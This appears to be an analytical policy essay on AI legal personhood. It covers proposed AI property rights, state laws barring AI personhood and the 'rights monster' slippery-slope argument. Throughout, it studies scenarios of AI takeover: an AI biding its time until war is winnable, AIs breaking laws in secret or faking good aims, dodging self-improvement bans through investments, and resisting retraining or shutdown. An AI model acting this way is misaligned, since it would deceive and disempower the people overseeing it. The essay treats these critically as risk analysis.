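The draft argues that a more capable AI would gain more from trade, because its time on the chips would be worth more. But the gain also depends on how long the AI would take to do the repair itself, and a more capable AI might need only a hundredth of the time. If the value of chip time rose tenfold while the time needed fell a hundredfold, the most the AI would pay for the repair would drop from $50 to $5.

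Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that people can live on the proceeds. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed and stabling. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if the AI's scarcest resource is one that people also need to survive. An AI that is short of energy might take over the world's power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a capable AI would solve the shortage instead, perhaps by building fusion reactors. It might, but until then every power station would be worth more to the AI than to the people who depend on it.

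The forum essay offers a different reason for hope. It argues that by the time people have nothing to sell, they will also be too weak to get in an AI's way, so the AI would have little reason to harm them. Modern governments, for example, rarely see hunter-gatherers as a threat. But settlers often drove hunter-gatherers off their land simply because the settlers wanted it.

The same author thinks AIs might protect weaker beings because they expect newer systems to surpass them. That expectation could give AIs a reason to respect the property of older AIs. But they could still treat humans differently, just as societies that look after their old people often treat animals badly.

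### Whether rights would help an AI attack later

In the worked example, an AI with a 50% chance of winning a war keeps the peace while its trade is good. But if it grows richer for ten years and its chance of winning rises to 95%, attacking becomes worth 76 to it and peace only 70. Rights would then have delayed the war until people were almost certain to lose.

Salib and Goldstein take this possibility seriously, but they think it would happen only if an AI started out moderately powerful, used its rights to become much stronger, and reached a point where it had almost nothing to lose from war or gain from trade. Since they expect a moderately powerful AI without rights to attack anyway, they think that, at worst, rights would delay the attack.

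That conclusion depends on their pessimism about AI without rights. Suppose such an AI has a 90% chance of attacking, and people have a 50% chance of losing if it does. The risk of disaster is then 45%. If rights cut the chance of an attack to 30% but raise the chance of losing to 95%, the risk falls to 28.5%, and rights would be worth granting. But if good training and supervision had already reduced the chance of an attack without rights to 20%, the risk would be only 10%, and granting the same rights would nearly triple it.

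The draft would limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or pay for political influence, and it could improve its abilities only under human oversight. It might have to record what it used its computing power for and give regulators a copy of its weights. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped the AI to escape control, even if the offence had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI a right to improve or copy itself, or a broad right to privacy, although people have similar rights.

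These duties would make the proposal much safer than full personhood if governments could enforce them. That would be difficult because wealth can be used in so many ways. For example, an AI forbidden to improve itself could invest in a human-run company that designs better chips, then benefit from those chips like any other customer. Regulators would have to decide which ordinary investments counted as self-improvement.

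Delay could also help people by giving them more time to build defences and learn how to train safer systems. Whether the AI or its opponents would gain more from ten years of peace depends on who controls the other AI systems, since those systems would probably produce most of the progress on both sides.

### Whether either side would believe the other

In the worked example, people would not gain from a war, because they own 90 and even a certain victory would leave them with 80. But a government might gain without a war, by taxing an AI's earnings at 99% or cancelling its contracts after it had delivered the vaccine, and the AI could not vote against the change.

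Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies can't vote either, and most governments still respect their property because they want to keep trading with them. This is a good answer for an AI that people still need, but it is less convincing in a crisis, as a case in the draft itself shows. Edward I, who restricted the Church's acquisition of land in 1279, expelled England's Jews in 1290 and took over many of the debts owed to them, although they had lent money to his subjects for generations.

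Foreign companies also have governments that can retaliate on their behalf. An AI would have no such ally unless another country protected it. It would be more secure if it could vote or fund politicians, but those rights would do the most to help it gain power over people.

A further difficulty is that AIs can rely less on rights that people can easily revoke. Some people worry that they could never take the rights back. The draft replies that if AIs did something terrifying, people would unite against them and the rights would probably not stand in the way. That should reassure people, but an AI could conclude from the same passage that its rights would disappear when it most needed them, perhaps because of something another AI had done.

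This problem has no complete solution, but it is smaller if the law punishes only the AIs responsible. A peaceful AI would then have a reason to report dangerous ones, because their crimes would threaten the system that protected its own property.

### Aims that leave no room for a bargain

Some goals can't be satisfied by trade. The forum essay's author gives the example of an AI that values stealing for its own sake, and thinks such goals would be rare. A critic replying to the essay thinks the problem is much wider. The critic writes that we could stop burglars from picking locks by giving them our money, but nobody would call that a solution to burglary. On this view, an AI that would benefit from breaking the law will look for a way to do so secretly, wherever the law draws the line.

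In the paperclip example, an AI that may own property can make more paperclips than one that can't, but it might make even more if it could also get away with starting a pandemic that removed its competitors. The author replies that a law can make honest trade the best strategy for a very wide range of goals, as it does for most people. The critic answers that most people obey the law because they want to fit in, and never seriously consider murder. If nearly everyone, including police officers and judges, obeyed only when it benefited them, the law would be much harder to enforce.

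Companies are a useful comparison because they have no feelings and still trade peacefully most of the time. They also mislead customers, pollute rivers and lobby for weaker rules when that is profitable. As the critic points out, companies are run by people, who need clean air as much as anyone else. The comparison suggests that the law could control many selfish AIs while people were still in charge of enforcing it.

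The critic's other argument is that a bargain may amount to extortion. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that two rational sides should usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, because war is wasteful. But the settlement depends on what each side could get by fighting. If the AI in the worked example has a 95% chance of winning, war is worth 76 to it and 4 to people. Leaving aside future trade, the two sides could agree on any split that gives the AI at least 76 and people at least 4. People would avoid a war but keep at most 24 of the 90 they used to own.

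The essay's author thinks people could still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create much new wealth. That is possible, since 24% of a much larger economy might pay for a comfortable retirement. But people who live on what a stronger party allows them have already lost control, even if nobody has attacked them. They would also have little protection if the AI asked for more the following year.

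### Whether better training would make the bargain unnecessary

The critic also asks why anyone should bargain with an AI over its goals if its developers can choose them. If training can produce an AI that doesn't want to start pandemics, it can presumably produce one that doesn't want to own property. And if training can't produce the first kind of AI, property rights won't make the AI safe.

The essay describes rights as insurance in case training fails. If training succeeded, little would be lost by granting them, because an AI with good aims could give its earnings to people. But the comparison with insurance is poor because rights would also make some failures worse, since an AI that only pretended to have good aims would keep both its earnings and its rights.

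Rights could also interfere with training. If the right to sue for harm covered retraining, people would give up their main way of correcting an AI with bad aims. If it didn't, the AI would still have a reason to resist, and the proposal is meant to remove that reason.

The critic considers only complete success and complete failure, which leaves out the case where a bargain would be most useful. Training might produce an AI that would never kill anyone but still wants computing time for its own project. Such an AI would have something to gain from trade and no wish to fight a war, and people could probably satisfy it at little expense. A developer could offer it that computing time today without any change in the law, but the AI could not sue if the developer broke its promise.

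## Laws that bar AI from personhood

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed exclusion laws, which bar AI from rights of the kind that Salib and Goldstein propose. Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to Alexander and Caviola (2026). No fifth state appears to have passed one since they published that count on 1 September, though most state legislatures do not meet in the autumn.

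| State | In force since | Rule on AI | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | July 2022 | Nobody may grant it personhood | 50–17 | 30–5 |
| North Dakota | April 2023 | The word "person" in state law does not include it | 85–5 | 47–0 |
| Utah | May 2024 | Public bodies may neither grant nor recognise its personhood | 58–11 | 19–6 |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | The word "person" in state law does not include it | 93–2 | 26–6 |

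### What each law forbids

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". As Liebman recounts, the first version of the bill also denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which would have covered human beings and arguably companies. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, soon replaced it with a version that specified "nonhuman" animals and preserved the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law already recognised. The law does not define personhood, so if an AI received just one of the rights that come with personhood, such as standing to sue, a judge would have to decide whether that amounted to granting it personhood.

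Utah's law does define legal personhood, as the rights and obligations of a human individual or of any other legal person, so it denies AI the legal status of a company as well as that of a human. It binds the courts, local councils, rule-making agencies and the legislature itself. It forbids them to "recognize" AI personhood as well as to grant it, whereas Idaho's law mentions only granting. If another state or country made an AI a legal person and that AI sued a customer in Utah, the court would probably have to refuse to hear the suit. The ban on the legislature is weaker than it looks, because a later legislature could repeal the law by an ordinary vote.

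North Dakota and Tennessee only changed their legal definitions of "person" to exclude AI. A North Dakota law that gives a right to "any person" therefore does not give it to an AI "unless the context otherwise requires", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the state code. Alexander and Caviola count both states' laws as bans on AI personhood, while Liebman, who discusses only North Dakota's, does not think it prohibits personhood. The text supports Liebman's reading, since the legislature could still give AI a right to make contracts without repealing anything.

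Both states had considered stronger bills. The original text from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly would have denied personhood to corporations too, although another clause would have let existing ones keep their status. Tennessee's original bill also defined "life" to exclude AI. The state senate narrowed the bill to cover only the word "person" on the day it passed, according to LegiList's *SB 837*.

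The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged Utah's law in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law was vague and unconstitutional. A trial court dismissed the case in May 2025, ruling that it could not decide the dispute. But The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) described the challenge as still pending a year later, so the group may have appealed.

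### Broader bills

Newer bills go beyond the word "person" and list things that an AI may not do.

| State | Proposal | What it would add to a ban on personhood | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | HB 469 | No marriage, company office or property | In committee |
| Missouri | HB 1769 and a similar Senate bill | The same | Committee hearings in early 2026, but not passed |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | No marriage or other legal rights | Not passed |
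| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Little | Passed the House 94–2 in March, but not among the four laws in force |
| Kentucky | A request for a 2027 bill | No using AI as a shield from criminal liability | Not yet introduced |

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most detailed of these measures. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient", void any attempt to marry one, and bar them from serving as company officers, directors or managers, or in similar roles. Everything an AI earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused. Owners would have to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, and could not escape liability by labelling a system "aligned".

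The bill also covers a carmaker that uses a subsidiary to avoid liability. A victim could claim against the parent company after showing, for example, that it had deliberately given the subsidiary too little money to pay damages. This addresses the complaint about liability far more directly than the four existing laws do.

Some of the wording is loose. Luna, the AI that manages a shop in San Francisco, is a "manager" in the everyday sense but holds no office in company law. Ohio's courts would have to decide which sense the legislature meant. In Missouri, a representative of the state's chamber of commerce similarly told the committee that the Senate bill's unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and discourage investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*.

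Ohio's bill had three hearings in the autumn of 2025 and has not advanced since. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the committee considering it. On 9 November 2026 he said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. If the bill doesn't pass before the session ends in December, a legislator will have to introduce it again.

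### Why the sponsors wanted them

Concerns about AI played little part in the first laws. Nichols told Idaho's legislators that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources, and that farming interests had come to her because they feared rights for livestock. Her main AI example was a Texas brothel that she said had been about to give its robots workers' rights. A company did announce a robot brothel in Houston in 2018, and the city council quickly prohibited such businesses. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, complained that lawyers and environmentalists were "arming themselves" with personhood, and several opponents at the hearings wanted to talk about saving the Great Salt Lake.

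A bill in Washington State had the same motive. Voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, and three months later a state representative introduced the bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". It listed AI among the things barred from legal personhood, along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review found the same 11 categories, copied from Utah, in bills in South Carolina and Missouri.

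Several sponsors also have religious reasons. Claggett appeals to *imago dei*, the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image, and expects that AI will never be sentient. Mark Pody, a sponsor in Tennessee, wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". Nichols wrote in an email to the law professor Sital Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and "the Creator—not algorithms" (Kalantry, 2025).

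Kalantry finds Idaho's and Utah's bans on AI personhood hard to reconcile with their other laws. Both states give embryos some of the protections that persons have because embryos are genetically human, and refuse AI personhood because AI is not. Yet both treat companies, which have no genes, as persons.

Sponsors of the newer bills usually cite accountability. Claggett wants courts to hold the human wrongdoer responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Cody Maynard, Oklahoma's sponsor, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and worries that the makers of self-driving cars could blame a crash on the software (Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). Adrielle Camuel, who put forward the Kentucky proposal, wants to stop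 criminals from blaming AI for their crimes, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

This reason has wider appeal than the earlier ones. By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah voted 162 to 5 for the laws, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. But the Tennessee and Oklahoma bills, which are mainly about blame for what machines do, each had only two opponents in the lower house. Many Democrats must have voted for them, and Camuel is also a Democrat.

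Fear of an AI takeover plays little part in these efforts to bar AI from personhood. The sponsors of Tennessee's bill come closest to raising it. Their announcement, Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), warns of companies appointing AI chief executives and of candidates trying to run AI systems for public office, two of the routes to power that Harari describes. But the sponsors present these, along with suicides linked to chatbots, as threats to human dignity and rights rather than as steps towards a permanent loss of control. Nichols said she did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences", which also has more to do with people's status than with human survival.

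People who fear an AI takeover have still welcomed the laws. Brakel finds them encouraging and quotes Max Tegmark, the chairman of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks granting robots rights would be the dumbest thing humanity has ever done, "and probably the last". A law can protect people from a danger its sponsors never considered, so their motives matter less than whether these laws would stop the AI that Harari and Yampolskiy describe.

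### Whether the laws stop an AI from running a company

Laws that bar AI from personhood would not stop an AI from running a company. Alexander and Caviola point out that these laws leave open whether a non-person can run a corporation. All four states still treat companies as persons, and Harari's main fear is of companies with no human behind them.

Suppose a founder in Tennessee uses Bayern's route to leave a bookkeeping LLC under a program's control. The program is not a person under Tennessee law, but it doesn't need to be, because the LLC owns the money, signs the contracts and can sue. Whether the LLC survives without members depends on LLC law, which the exclusion law does not change.

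Legislators in Idaho and Utah raised corporate personhood, but neither discussion addressed who, or what, might be running a company. In Idaho, Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols why companies should be persons if other non-human things could not be, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not interfere with companies. In Utah, a senator wrongly told a hearing that corporations had never received personhood.

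The laws might still hinder an AI-run company. LLC statutes often define a manager as a "person", so an AI may not be able to be a manager in North Dakota and Tennessee, unless the LLC statute has its own definition of "person". This wouldn't affect Bayern's route, in which the company follows the software without appointing it to anything. In Utah, a judge could reason that a company permanently controlled by software effectively gives the software the rights of a legal person. Kurki's test would support that reading. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI. A court that agreed would have to decide which prevails.

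| | Idaho and Utah | North Dakota and Tennessee | Ohio and Missouri bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI owns property in its own name | Barred | Not a "person" under laws on ownership | Barred |
| AI holds office in a company | Not mentioned | Possibly barred, by definition | Barred |
| Company follows an AI's decisions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Barred only if this counts as a "similar role" |
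| Human officer signs whatever an AI produces | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but poor supervision may be negligent |

The bills in Ohio and Missouri would do much more, because they would void the appointment of an AI manager. They would rule out the A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose, unless humans held its offices. They would also prevent either state from copying Delaware's plan for AI-managed companies.

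Ohio's bill also has a gap, because the "owner" of an AI system can be a corporation. If the Tennessee founder moved to Ohio, the LLC could count as the owner of the program that makes its decisions. The LLC would then keep the program's earnings, pay for the harm the program did, and have a duty to supervise the program. The ban on AI managers would keep the program from in effect supervising itself, because the LLC would have to find somebody else to act for it. But that could be a figurehead, as critics of Argentina's bill fear, or possibly another company.

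A business could also register in another state. Ohio's ban would cover "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", but courts normally let the state of registration decide how a company organises itself. If Delaware allowed AI managers, an Ohio judge would have to choose between that custom and the Ohio statute. One state's exclusion law cannot settle this, just as New York could not keep its limits on company size once New Jersey had dropped its own.

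The US Constitution limits these laws too. Ehrett reports that the chatbot company Character.AI, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, argued that the First Amendment protects speech, "not just human speakers". If the Supreme Court accepted that argument for AI systems in their own right, a state could not remove the protection by declaring that AI is not a person.

The laws are most useful for blocking the rights that Brakel most fears AI gaining. A judge in Utah could not rule that a million copies of a model were entitled to vote or to own themselves, however moving their arguments. This protection has few drawbacks, but it also adds little for now, because only citizens can vote in federal and state elections and no court has come close to recognising an AI as a citizen.

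### Public opinion and other countries

American voters seem to agree with the legislators. Noble Predictive Insights polled registered voters in June 2026 for the news service The Center Square. As Brakel describes the options, 77% said AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, and 11% said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The other 12% were unsure or gave another answer.

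The margin is too large to be an accident of wording, but the wording leaves it unclear what people were rejecting. "Legal rights or personhood" covers everything from a ban on cruelty to the right to vote. The options also aren't mutually exclusive. Someone who wants people to control AI might still want an AI-run company to hold assets that its victims could claim, which is roughly what Delaware is considering. That person would probably have chosen "tool". The poll is therefore good evidence that people oppose giving AI the rights of citizens, but weak evidence of what they think about narrower forms of legal status.

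Opinion on rights for nature is quite different from opinion on rights for AI, although three of the four laws treat the two alike. Utah's legislature banned a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake even though a student had told legislators about a state survey in which 60% of residents supported it.

AI researchers are less certain about machine minds than the wording of the bills suggests. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 researchers, whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within ten years. Ohio's bill would declare that AI has none, regardless of future developments. This would do nothing to prevent a takeover, since an AI can manage money without feeling anything.

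Outside the United States, governments have mostly neither granted AI personhood nor banned it. The European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of "electronic persons" provoked a backlash from technologists, and Ehrett finds no sign of the idea in the Parliament's later resolutions. Saudi Arabia has never published a document showing that the robot Sophia is a citizen, according to Liebman. Unlike Utah's law, Argentina's bill would allow AI-run companies.

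The Catholic Church's position is closer to that of the American sponsors. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences", and insists that those who design and deploy them remain accountable. The United Foundation for AI Rights, a campaign group, opposes bans on AI personhood and compares them to the laws that once denied women the vote.

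## Whether the danger justifies refusing every legal status

A legislator who accepts the existential-threat objection still has to decide which legal statuses to refuse AI. The narrowest position is that AI should never have full personhood, with a vote and a right to exist. A broader one is that AI should also never own property or make contracts in its own name. The broadest is that AI should have no legal status, not even protection from cruelty. Each position includes the one before it, so each needs a stronger premise.

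Full personhood is the easiest to refuse, because whoever made the most copies of an AI would control elections, however well the copies meant.

To justify denying AIs the right to own property and make contracts, the legislator must also believe that an AI could use wealth to gain control, that penalties would not deter it, and that no cap on its wealth or human supervisor would be enough to prevent this. To justify denying them every legal status, the legislator must believe either that a harmless status would lead to a dangerous one, or that protecting an AI from cruelty would itself stop people from controlling it.

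### The added risk

AI might take control whether or not it has legal rights. A legal status should therefore get the blame only for the difference it makes:

added risk = chance of takeover with the status − chance of takeover without it

An AI without any legal status can still exercise power by working through a company whose owner signs whatever it produces. Property rights would mainly make that power permanent, because nobody could dismiss an AI that owned itself. Without them, the company's owner can still dismiss the AI, sell the business or go to the police.

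The size of the added risk depends on how strong the AI is. The percentages in this table are only an illustration.

| Strength of the AI | Takeover without rights | Takeover with rights to own and contract | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than governments | 0% | 0% | None |
| Strong in business, but reliant on courts and banks | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Stronger than any government | 60% | 60% | None |

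The top and bottom rows are a problem for critics of AI personhood, because a weak AI is no threat even with rights and a very strong one doesn't need rights to take control. Alexander and Caviola accept that legal rights might help an AI accumulate wealth and political power, but add that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without any legal status.

A law denying personhood to a superhuman AI would do little to restrain it. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with the options. The humans who lived there would still soon hold nearly all the real power. The example is meant to warn that property law would not protect people from superhuman AI, but it also counts against relying on laws that deny AI personhood.

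The dilemma overlooks a middle case. An AI might be better than every human bookkeeper but still need a bank to hold its money and a court to make customers pay. Such an AI could become a danger only if courts protected its gains, because otherwise officials could take its money whenever they liked. The quiet accumulation of assets that Harlan described in The Hill is a threat of this kind.

A very strong AI may also have to pass through this middle stage, and legal rights could protect it while people are still able to stop it. Suppose a government tries to close an AI's business and the case takes three years. By the time the judge rules, the AI will be only 16% richer if its wealth grows by 5% a year, but eight times as rich if its wealth doubles every year. A court could prevent this by freezing the AI's assets at the start, but only if the law allowed a freeze before anyone had proved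 wrongdoing.

The added risk therefore depends on how long the middle stage lasts. Courts would have to handle many such cases if that stage lasted 20 years, but AI's legal status would hardly matter if it went from harmless to unstoppable in a few months.

Property rights might even reduce the risk. Salib and Goldstein think they would, although they concede that such rights are "not a panacea". In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that AIs that owned property would hesitate to rob humans, since each would fear losing its own property next. Guive's analogy is Alaska, where everything is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and seize it all, but Guive thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. This argument does not depend on AIs wanting anything people make.

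If Anyone Builds It answers that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as people who respect each other's property don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Colonial history supports this, because governments that carefully protected settlers' property also seized the land of people outside their legal system. Guive replies that AIs will develop inside our legal system, but accepts that this argument would fail if one AI suddenly overtook everybody else, and puts the chance of runaway self-improvement in software at 5–10%. But the case for gradual change relies partly on weaknesses of early 2026 systems, such as trouble booking flights, that newer agents have largely overcome.

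It is therefore unclear whether letting AIs own property and make contracts would raise or lower the risk that they take control. But Guive's argument gives no reason for an AI to need the right to vote.

### The slippery slope to a "rights monster"

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the most direct case for refusing AI almost any legal status or right. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is the president of the Future of Life Institute. They argue that AI is not a natural person, because a natural person must have a single consciousness that lasts over time and can feel both joy and pain. They think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that swarms of agents would have the wrong kind of consciousness even if they were conscious. They also argue that making AI a juristic person, like a company, would start a slide towards human disempowerment,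 and that almost any other right would do the same.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, summarises the steps of the argument, starting with the claim that AI rights inherently mean a loss of control because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. That is true of a right to run one's own affairs, but prisoners remain locked up even though they have a right to food and medical care. Similarly, a right can protect an AI from certain treatment without reducing people's power over what it does.

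Hoel also argues that AIs with votes would soon outnumber human voters, because people can clone them. He is right about votes, but cloning does not make every right dangerous. A million copies with a right not to suffer needlessly would have no more say in government than one copy.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that some AIs would use almost any rights they had to "ratchet" towards full personhood, even if they did not deserve it. Unlike companies, AIs can plead their own case, and people easily come to see a chatbot as somebody. Fernando (2026), in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, expects a similar progression from belief that AI is conscious to concern for its welfare and then to personhood. Ehrett adds that law develops by analogy, so each new right becomes an argument for another.

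Suppose an AI protected from cruelty could gain four more rights in order: to sue through a guardian, to own property, to make contracts, and to vote. If each step has a 50% chance of following the one before, the AI has about a 6% chance of getting the vote. If each has a 90% chance, the AI's chance is 66%. Campaigners can also keep trying, and a proposal with a 10% chance of passing each year has an 88% chance of passing within 20 years.

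History suggests that giving AI property rights is more likely to lead to further rights than giving it legal protection. Britain's Parliament banned cruelty to cattle in 1822, and cattle still can't own property. American companies began with the rights to own property and to sue, and later gained a constitutional right to spend money on elections. Companies had money and people who could use it to hire lawyers and lobbyists, while cattle had neither. Unlike a cow, a chatbot can argue for itself, but it can already do that without any rights.

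An AI company could still supply the money. Fernando warns that companies could use claims of consciousness as the "ultimate shield" against scrutiny, liability and competition. A developer facing a recall might cite its model's welfare as a reason to avoid it, much as a factory owner might cite the workers' jobs.

In his final step, Hoel argues that AI-run companies offer a shortcut. He fears that Delaware's plan could start the slide in 2027, because an AI in charge of a company could use all the rights companies have won over several centuries. This argument is more convincing than the ratchet because it doesn't require giving AI any new rights. But it supports a rule about who may run a company. A law refusing AI every legal status could leave the shortcut open, as most existing exclusion laws do.

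Companies with human owners already use their rights to defend their AI, and they don't need the AI to be a legal person to do so. Schneier (2026) explains in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that Character.AI's free-speech defence relied partly on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge did not accept that argument in May 2025, but OpenAI has since pleaded free speech in a similar case.

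Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations are narrower than a ban on every status. They want to avoid the slippery slope, but they also want a natural person in control of every AI system, a register of AIs, and decisions that humans can read in court, so that nobody can escape liability by using a program that no one understands. They also want developers to build AI that is as unlikely as possible to be conscious. Hoel would still let organisations made up of people include AI. Someone who rejected the slippery slope argument entirely could support the rules on control, registration and readability, because they would be useful for AI that remains a tool.

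### Whether lawmakers could take a status back

The slippery slope matters less if lawmakers can later withdraw the rights they grant. Legal rights have been withdrawn before, although Chesterman writes that the circle of legal personality widens slowly but "rarely shrinks". Women in New Jersey who owned enough property could vote from 1776 until 1807, when the state legislature limited the vote to men. Nazi Germany took citizenship from its Jews in 1935. An Indian court declared the Ganges a legal person in March 2017, and the country's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

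These cases suggest that governments can take a legal status away from holders who cannot defend it. An AI protected only from cruelty would be less able to defend its status than one with billions of dollars, a team of lawyers and half a million dependent customers. Chesterman's remark is therefore a better reason to deny AI property rights than to deny it protection from cruelty.

Chesterman himself favours "guardianship today, openness tomorrow", and sets out four options:

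1. States could reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions.
2. They could make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines, as people do after a revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.
3. They could let AI act for people in limited fields, such as trading or logistics, but never in its own name.
4. They could agree an international charter, so that no country upset the others by granting or denying recognition alone.

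Reserving legal personality for humans and their institutions would still leave AI free to run companies. A ban on creating dangerous machines would be the most effective option against a very powerful AI, which would be dangerous with or without rights. But Chesterman notes that a ban could drive development underground or abroad, and that lawyers would struggle to define which machines are too much like a human mind. Letting AI act only on behalf of people is the most practical option for now, since software already makes trades for banks. A charter could prevent the kind of competition between jurisdictions that undid American limits on company size, but Chesterman describes progress towards global institutions as halting at best.

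Lawmakers could also make a status easier to withdraw by giving it an expiry date. If AI persons had rights for only five years at a time, their supporters would have to win a vote to renew them, whereas with permanent rights they would only have to block a repeal. An expiry date would work best if lawmakers also decided in advance who would receive the AI's property.

### The case against blanket bans

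Alexander and Caviola think legislatures should not rule out AI personhood yet, though they do not want it for today's language models. They worry that future AI agents may need some legal status, and that bans passed now would be hard to undo.

Their practical argument concerns liability. If an AI agent commits a crime on its own initiative, a victim may be unable to show that any human or company was at fault. A law could make the AI responsible. Since the agent would need money or computing power to pursue its goals, a judge could influence it by taking those resources away.

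Strict liability would close much of this gap without creating a new legal person. It makes the developer or user pay for the harm even if nobody was careless, and Alexander and Caviola accept that it may suit today's models. The harder case is an agent that nobody is responsible for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways this could happen. Someone could set up an agent to act on the agent's own behalf, or an agent could outlive its human principal.

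Courts have long been able to deal with property whose owner is missing by hearing a case formally brought against the property itself. Alexander and colleagues mention an 1828 example, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. The wine was not a legal person, but the form of the case let the court decide who should have it. A court could similarly take control of an ownerless AI and whatever money it had been using. That might compensate the victims, but it would not give other AIs a reason to behave well unless they had something of their own to lose.

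Alexander and Caviola also object to the bills that declare AI non-sentient because they would settle a scientific dispute by statute. This is a good reason to delete those declarations, but not to reject the bills' other rules. A legislature can deny AI the right to own shares without taking a view on whether AI is sentient.

They propose targeted bans instead. A legislature could, for example, forbid AI to vote or marry, or deny it bank accounts or access to the stock market. They also want committees to study the question and researchers to test narrow forms of status on a small scale.

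The targeted bans weaken the argument about liability, because an AI with no bank account would struggle to pay damages, and one with few assets would have little to fear from a fine. Alexander and Caviola also suggest that voting might teach AI civic duty. A developer could teach this without using real elections, where a million copies of an AI could change the result.

Laws can be hard to undo, but a ban is easier to repeal than a grant of rights. Nobody would lose any property if Tennessee repealed its exclusion law, whereas repealing a law that had let AIs own businesses might hurt the businesses' lenders, employees and customers, and the AIs might demand compensation. This is a reason to wait before letting AIs own property, provided that waiting does little harm.

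AI has no legal rights now, so a legislature can wait without passing a ban. A ban would mainly stop judges from recognising AI persons on their own. That has some merit, because a judge decides one case between two parties, while a legislature can set limits on wealth, create a register and arrange supervision at the same time. A law could bar courts from recognising AI persons and leave the legislature free to create a narrower status later. The laws in North Dakota and Tennessee come close to this.

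### If some AI can suffer

Waiting would do serious harm if AI systems were suffering in the meantime. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) dismisses this worry, arguing that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. If that is wrong, the number of victims could be enormous. A 1% chance that a billion copies can suffer is, on average, as bad as the certain suffering of ten million.

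In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects that within a few years of the first AIs whose welfare matters, the combined interests of such AIs would outweigh those of all humans. Suleyman finds this unacceptable and calls granting rights and moral protections to a far more intelligent system "a recipe for disaster".

Suleyman's fear is reasonable if each AI would have an equal claim on the world's resources. If every AI had a right to keep running and used one kilowatt, a billion of them would need about 8,800 terawatt-hours a year, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Alexander and Simon mention that a right to continued existence might include a right to energy, though they do not endorse the idea.

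A ban on cruelty to AIs only requires people not to do certain things, so it is as easy to obey with a billion AIs as with one. Anthropic already lets some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, which costs the company little and gives the models no power outside the chat.

Ehrett's analogy with animals shows how the law could protect an AI and still leave humans in control. Ehrett thinks that when courts treat an AI as more independent than a tool, they should look to cases about animals, so that humans still hold the rights and duties. In England, for example, it is a crime to make a dog suffer unnecessarily, but a court can still order a dangerous dog to be destroyed.

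Chesterman suggests that laws against the wanton destruction of social robots might protect human sensibilities more than the robots. Such laws would give robots no more power than vandalism laws give statues.

Protection becomes dangerous when it covers the means of stopping an AI. To remove AIs' motive for a takeover, *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving them inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist, comparable to a human's right to bodily integrity. But a court could not take those resources to collect a fine, and officials might be unable to disconnect a dangerous AI. A badly worded cruelty law could have a similar effect if judges decided that retraining was cruel or that safety tests caused distress.

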